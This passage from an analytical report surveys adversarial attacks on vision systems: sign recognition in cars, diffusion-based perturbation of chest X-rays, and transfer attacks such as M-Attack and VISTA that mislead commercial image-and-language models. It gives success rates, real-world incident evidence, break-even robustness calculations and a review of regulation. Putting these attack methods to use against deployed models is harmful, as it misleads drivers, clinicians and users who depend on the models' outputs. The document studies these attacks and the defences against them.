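The tests also include too few runs to measure success rates precisely. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, and three failures with a rate as high as 56%. Wang and colleagues explain that many more runs would have taken so long that the light would have changed. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the calculation counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

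Additional sensors or maps could also catch a false reading. But Wang and colleagues found 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and 12 of them mention only cameras in their manuals and on their websites. If the system fails to show a sign, the main safeguard is the driver, who can still see it.

### Medical images and human readers

A human check helps only if the altered picture looks wrong to the person checking it. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this with clinicians in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. Their attack adds noise to a compressed version of the X-ray instead of adding a pattern to the X-ray itself. A diffusion model then rebuilds the picture, guided by a short text prompt. The attacker adjusts how the model encodes one placeholder word in the prompt until the classifier gives the wrong diagnosis.

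They measured the damage by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen sick patient than to a healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The attack lowered AUROC to between 0.39 and 0.56 for several classifiers that detect atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and to between 0.44 and 0.49 for classifiers that detect many diseases at once.

Clinicians read 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images and 73.8% of the altered multi-disease images the same way as the originals. The first figure is good evidence that the classifiers failed on images that still showed the right diagnosis. The second is weaker evidence, because about a quarter of the images had changed enough to alter a clinician's reading. The attack sets no fixed limit on pixel changes, so these results aren't comparable with robust accuracy measured at a limit of 8/255.

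A clinician who reads every X-ray would therefore catch many of these errors. This protection is much weaker if the hospital uses the classifier to decide which X-rays a clinician reads first, or at all. The attack requires the classifier's weights and a way to replace images inside the hospital's systems, and a person with that much access might have easier ways to cause harm.

Adversarial training may reduce performance on normal inputs only slightly when a medical task is narrow. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tested a network that finds faint objects in CT scans of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient. The strongest attack succeeded almost half the time. Adversarial training reduced that success rate to 7% for detecting the objects, and to 13% when the network also had to locate them, with no loss of performance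 on normal scans. Scans of real patients vary far more than scans of a phantom, so adversarial training could reduce performance more in a hospital.

### Large image-and-language models

Many products now use general models that can describe pictures and answer questions about them. These models are much larger than VGG16 and are trained on far more data, but adversarial images can fool them too.

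Attackers can't see the weights of the commercial models, so they use transfer. They choose a source picture, such as a bird, and a target picture, such as a piece of rusty metal. They then change the source slightly until several public image encoders (the parts of models that turn pictures into lists of numbers) represent it much as they represent the target. If the commercial model's encoder has learned similar representations, the model describes rusty metal when given the bird picture.

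M-Attack, an attack of this kind, compares random crops of the two images instead of the whole images. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested M-Attack and their own method, VISTA, on newer models. VISTA hides parts of the picture and asks a model to describe what is left, which shows where changes are likely to have the most effect. It can question either a public model or the target itself, which takes 121 queries per picture. They used 100 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255:

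| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| VISTA, questioning a public model | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questioning the target | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| The same, matching all three target keywords | 22% | 17% | 13% |

In the first three rows, an attack succeeds if a language model rates the description's similarity to the target at 0.3 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Human judges agreed with this measure on 93.7% of 300 samples, but it is lenient. In the last row, the description must mention or imply all three keywords chosen for the target picture, which happened far less often. However, a description that is wrong in some other way doesn't count as a success in any row.

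Longer reasoning does not remove the weakness. The version of VISTA that queries a public model succeeded on 81% of pictures against OpenAI's o3 and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking. Without extended thinking, the rate against Claude was 64%, a difference smaller than the margin of error, which is nearly 10 points with 100 pictures.

Still newer models are also vulnerable. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, improved M-Attack by averaging the gradients from several crops at each step:

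| Attack | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Improved version | 97% | 60% | 61% |

It is hard to say whether models are becoming more robust. M-Attack's success rate fell from 96% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures come from two studies whose settings may differ. Within a single study, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), one attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33% and 47% of the time on two small GPT-5 models. That attack altered the accompanying text as well as the picture, so its results do not measure the robustness of vision alone.

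None of these tests used the commercial models' own gradients. An attacker with full access to the models would probably fool them more often, just as PGD run on VGG16 itself fools it more often than images transferred from another network.

### Evidence on real attackers

It is much less clear whether anyone outside research uses such attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

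The researchers also examined data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why security staff don't prioritise defences against adversarial examples. They argue, in part, that an attacker with a goal such as stealing a password will choose the cheapest way to achieve it. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

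The argument also concerns the system around the model. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the early ones are meant to stop attacks that need many queries. Its decisions also take time and depend on more than one layer, so an attacker can't easily learn how the deep-learning model responded to a given message.

Documented attacks on vision systems fit this pattern. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, includes a case in which two people in China deceived a tax office's face recognition system as part of a fraud worth about $77 million. They turned photographs into videos and fed these to the system in place of a live camera picture, which did not require a small, calculated change to the pixels. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases from the same catalogue and points out that researchers carried out some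 of the attacks without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Their operators don't let outsiders query them, and an attacker can't easily change one input feature without changing others. Image classifiers are more exposed because many accept pictures from anyone and an attacker can change each pixel separately.

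The absence of reports is weak evidence that attacks don't happen. A wrong label looks the same whether it came from an attack or an ordinary mistake, and a company that discovers an attack may keep it secret. Suppose that each attack has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of no reports would then be 36% after 20 attacks and less than 0.01% after 200. The absence of reports is therefore evidence against frequent attacks, unless attacks almost never become public, but only weak evidence against occasional ones.

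The phishing data have a similar gap. Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about. As the tests on VGG16 showed, a strong attack such as PGD can leave a network confident in the wrong answer, and a page that fooled the detector this way would not have been in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. Their evidence also dates from 2022, when making an adversarial example took more expertise than it does now that AI agents can write attack code.

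### When a robust network makes fewer errors

How often attacks happen matters because robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Write A and R for the ordinary network's clean and robust accuracy, and A′ and R′ for the robust network's. The ordinary network's error rate is

(1 − q) × (1 − A) + q × (1 − R),

and the robust network's has the same form. The two are equal when

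q = (A − A′) / [(A − A′) + (R′ − R)].

Above this share, the robust network makes fewer errors. These are the break-even points for three networks at 8/255. The first comparison uses the ordinary VGG16 from the same study, and the other two use RobustBench's standard WideResNet-28-10:

| Robust network | Clean and robust accuracy | Ordinary network | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with DyART | 72.81%, 33.24% | 89.24%, 0% | 33% |
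| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14%, 44.04% | 94.78%, 0% | 15% |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68%, 73.71% | 94.78%, 0% | 1.5% |

For VGG16, the calculation is 16.43 / (16.43 + 33.24) = 0.33. A third of all pictures would have to be adversarial before the robust version made fewer errors, which is hard to imagine outside a system under constant attack. For the 2024 network the share is about one picture in 68. The expected numbers of errors in 10,000 pictures show how much more the choice matters for VGG16 when attacks are rare:

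| Share attacked | VGG16, ordinary | VGG16, DyART | WideResNet, ordinary | WideResNet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,076 | 2,719 | 522 | 632 |
| 1% | 1,165 | 2,759 | 617 | 652 |
| 5% | 1,522 | 2,917 | 996 | 732 |
| 40% | 4,646 | 4,302 | 4,313 | 1,431 |

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but an attacker would choose the errors that do the most damage. If an error on an attacked picture does c times as much harm as an ordinary one, the networks do equal expected harm when (1 − q) × (A − A′) = c × q × (R′ − R). If one picture in 1,000 is adversarial, the 2024 network is the better choice when c is more than about 15, but the robust VGG16 is the better choice only when c reaches nearly 500.

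The calculation also assumes that every attacker has full access to the network. An attacker without access, who relies on images made to fool a different network, would fool the ordinary VGG16 less often. The robust VGG16's accuracy under attack can't exceed its clean accuracy of 72.81%. If these transferred images fool the ordinary VGG16 on less than 18% of the pictures it would otherwise get right, its accuracy stays above 72.81%, and it makes fewer errors than the robust VGG16 no matter what share of the images are attacks.

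The comparison for the 2024 network is the least certain, because the ordinary WideResNet is much smaller and was trained on far fewer images. A buyer could instead choose the best standard network in Bunzel's comparison, which has 99.5% clean accuracy. If its robust accuracy is also 0%, the break-even share rises from 1.5% to 7.3%. The share would be even higher if a stronger attack lowered the robust network's measured accuracy.

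### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err, as well as attacks on training data and on pre-trained components, such as VGG16's published weights. Another article requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested.

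These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, this year's amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some forms of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

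The Act as passed in 2024 does not apply Article 15 directly to cars, but requires the European Commission to take the article's requirements into account when writing vehicle rules. Vehicle law would therefore be the main law governing a sign recognition system like those in the American tests.

Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a provider can test. A provider that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026, the European Parliament lists only one published standard, which covers quality management, and the rest are still in development.

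NIST's 2025 report on attacks against AI, AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance. It identifies adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most resilient defences against adversarial examples, and describes how each one reduces accuracy or adds computation. It also warns that most defences have experimental support but no guarantee, and that a developer probably can't maximise accuracy, robustness and fairness at once.

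International standards mainly prescribe a process. ISO/IEC 24029 describes statistical, empirical and formal ways to assess a neural network's robustness, but users must decide how much robustness is enough. For vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function reaches its limits, such as a camera that misreads a sign in fog. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks, and manufacturers that follow it analyse threats and assess risks throughout a vehicle's life. UN Regulation 155 makes a similar process a legal condition for approving new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it, including EU countries.

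Medical-device rules take much the same approach. US law requires makers of connected devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats that makers of AI devices should consider. The EU's medical-device regulation requires software makers to follow the state of the art in managing risks, including information security risks.

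None of these laws and standards sets a minimum robust accuracy or names a norm, budget or attack that every product must withstand, so an undefended VGG16 with 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 would not automatically fail any of them. But its maker would have to argue that the risk is acceptable, for example because a clinician reads every image or outsiders can't submit their own.

A fixed threshold would make products easier to compare, but a useful threshold is hard to write. Stickers on a stop sign exceed a budget of 8/255, so a car could meet a requirement at that budget and still miss the sign. Developers might also train or select networks to pass the attack named in the rule, and the VGG16 study showed that such a network may have no robustness to other attacks.
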